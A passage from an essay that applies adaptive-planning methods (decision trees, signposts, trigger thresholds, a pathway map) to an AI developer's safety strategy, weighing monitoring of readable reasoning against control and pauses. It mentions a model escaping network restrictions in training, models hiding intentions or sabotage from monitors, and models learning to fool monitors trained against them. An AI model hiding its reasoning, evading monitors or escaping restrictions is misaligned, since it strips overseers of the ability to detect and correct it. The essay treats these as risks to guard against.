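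The RAND decision tree points towards acting now, because a jump may come without warning and stopping a model after it has finished training may be too late. In September, an OpenAI model got past its network restrictions while still in training. Google DeepMind could reduce the danger by replacing one tenfold increase in computing power with two increases of about 3.2 times each, and running its tests between them. This shaping action would take longer, but it is largely within the company's control.

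### Reasoning that people can read

Hobbhahn's plan already depends on whether a model's reasoning remains readable and reflects the real reasons for its actions. If it does, the developer relies mainly on monitoring that reasoning. Otherwise, the developer relies on *control*, which means limiting what the model can do in case it is hostile. Hobbhahn wants control as a second line of defence even while the reasoning is readable. He also thinks readable reasoning would be worth keeping as long as it made models less than twice as expensive to use.

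The assumption is load-bearing because its failure would change the main defence, and it is vulnerable because developers might find that models do better when they reason in internal numbers instead of words. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring had become harder with GPT-6 Astra. In New Zealand's terms, this is an early signal. It gives developers good reason to start the hedging action while their monitors still work, though it does not show that monitoring has failed.

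To set a trigger, a developer could give models opportunities to misbehave, or train some to do so, and count how often monitors miss it. Suppose monitors miss 2 per cent of cases now and the developer's limit is 5 per cent. With 200 tests and a trigger of more than six misses, there is about an 11 per cent chance that the trigger fires when the true rate is still 2 per cent, and about a 12 per cent chance that it fails to fire when the rate has reached 5 per cent. With 1,000 tests and a trigger of more than 33 misses, both chances fall below 1 per cent. A developer can create hundreds of tests in a few days, whereas flood planners have to wait years for more readings.

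More tests will not help if the planted cases are too easy. A model that has learned by itself to hide its intentions may behave quite differently from one that researchers have trained to misbehave. Developers could also alter or remove a model's written reasoning to check whether the model uses it. If the answers hardly change, the model may be reaching them mainly through computation that the written reasoning doesn't show.

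Shah and colleagues also warn that a model trained to satisfy its monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The number of reported problems would then fall while the assumption was failing. Developers can avoid this by not training on the monitor's verdicts, though it is tempting to use them to correct the model.

### A small pathway map

A pathway map needs a target. Suppose a company wants to stop at least 95 per cent of sabotage attempts by its own models. It might have four options.

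| Option | Tipping point | What could follow | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor written reasoning | Monitors miss more than 5 per cent of planted attempts | Control, or a pause | Yes |
| Control the model by limiting its access and monitoring its actions | Testers acting as a hostile model succeed in more than 5 per cent of attempts | Internal monitoring, or a pause | Partly |
| Translate the model's internal activity into a form that people can check | Unknown | A pause | Not yet |
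| Pause work on stronger models | The company can no longer afford the delay | Whichever option is ready | Yes |

The obvious pathway starts with monitoring written reasoning and moves to control when the monitors miss too much. A pause could cover some of the time needed to build control. Hobbhahn imagines a company that will accept a delay of no more than three months. If control takes nine months to build, that company must start at least six months before its monitors reach their tipping point. A company with a year's lead could wait until its monitors failed and then pause for nine months, but that would leave it only three months ahead.

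Running both defences from the start, as Hobbhahn recommends, would be safer. If each missed 5 per cent of attempts and their failures were independent, one attempt in 400 would get past both. The failures probably would not be independent, because a model that can hide its plans in writing may also be good at disguising its actions.

The map is useful for deciding what to do first. Building control makes sense whether written reasoning lasts another three months or five years, and every later step on the map is easier if control is ready. But the company cannot put years along the bottom of the map, as planners can for a sea wall. To do that for monitoring, researchers would have to know how the share of missed cases changes as models improve. That share might rise slowly, or jump when a developer changes its training method.

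The third option, decoding a model's internal activity, is the hardest to place because Greenblatt and Larsen discuss it as something researchers might achieve. A company can fund the research, as the Dutch did with hardier crops, but should not count on it succeeding. If control fails before the research succeeds, the company can only pause, for as long as it can sustain the pause.

### When the planner moves the signpost

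RAND's advice to consider one failed assumption at a time worked poorly in this trial. If developers switched to models that reason without words, monitors could become unable to read the reasoning just as general ability jumped and powerful AI arrived sooner. Three of the four assumptions in the table might then fail together. The hedges for these three should therefore include at least one that does not depend on any of the other assumptions, such as the ability to shut a model down quickly.

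Another difficulty is that Google DeepMind helps cause the changes it would be watching. An AI company raises the time horizon whenever it trains a model better than all earlier ones, whereas the town's council does not make the sea rise. Even the company's safety work may raise it. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that making AI better at safety research may also improve its other abilities and bring dangerous systems closer.

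This makes forecasts harder to interpret. If Google DeepMind predicts that models will reach 20 hours in six months, the forecast depends partly on its own training schedule. The company could publish one forecast for its planned schedule and another for a delay, to show managers how much time the delay would gain. It would still have to guess how competitors would respond.

It also gives the company a conflict of interest. The people who choose the tests, train the models and decide whether a trigger has been reached may all work for the same managers. Dewar and colleagues advised planners to give each signpost to someone well placed to watch it. For an AI company, that person would need access to internal models but should not depend on the company for approval. An outside evaluator could hold the tests, record the triggers before training starts and report the results to the board and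 a regulator at the same time.
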